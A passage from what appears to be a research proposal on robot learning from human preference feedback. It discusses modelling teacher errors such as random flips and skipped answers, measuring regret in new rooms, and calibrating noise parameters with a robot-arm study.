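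The test should also include mistakes that don't follow the noisy-choice formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, provides simulated teachers who flip some answers at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, or skip questions when both clips are poor. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these errors to yes-or-no feedback on a single clip, which is close to approval. Skipping is especially relevant to side effects because, if people don't answer when both options cause damage, the robot gets the fewest labels in the situations where it most needs them. A model with a fixed probability of answering can't represent this.

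The researchers should measure regret on the task reward and true penalties combined, in new rooms with detours of different lengths. A robot that avoids every rug, however long the detour, would then score badly too.

The robot-arm study could provide a version of this test with real people. The researchers had defined which collisions were mild or severe, so they could score each participant's answers and estimate an error rate for every feedback format. They could fit the β values on half of the answers and train the robots on the other half. The noise model would be worth using if the calibrated robot still had lower regret than an uncalibrated one after accounting for the answers used in calibration.
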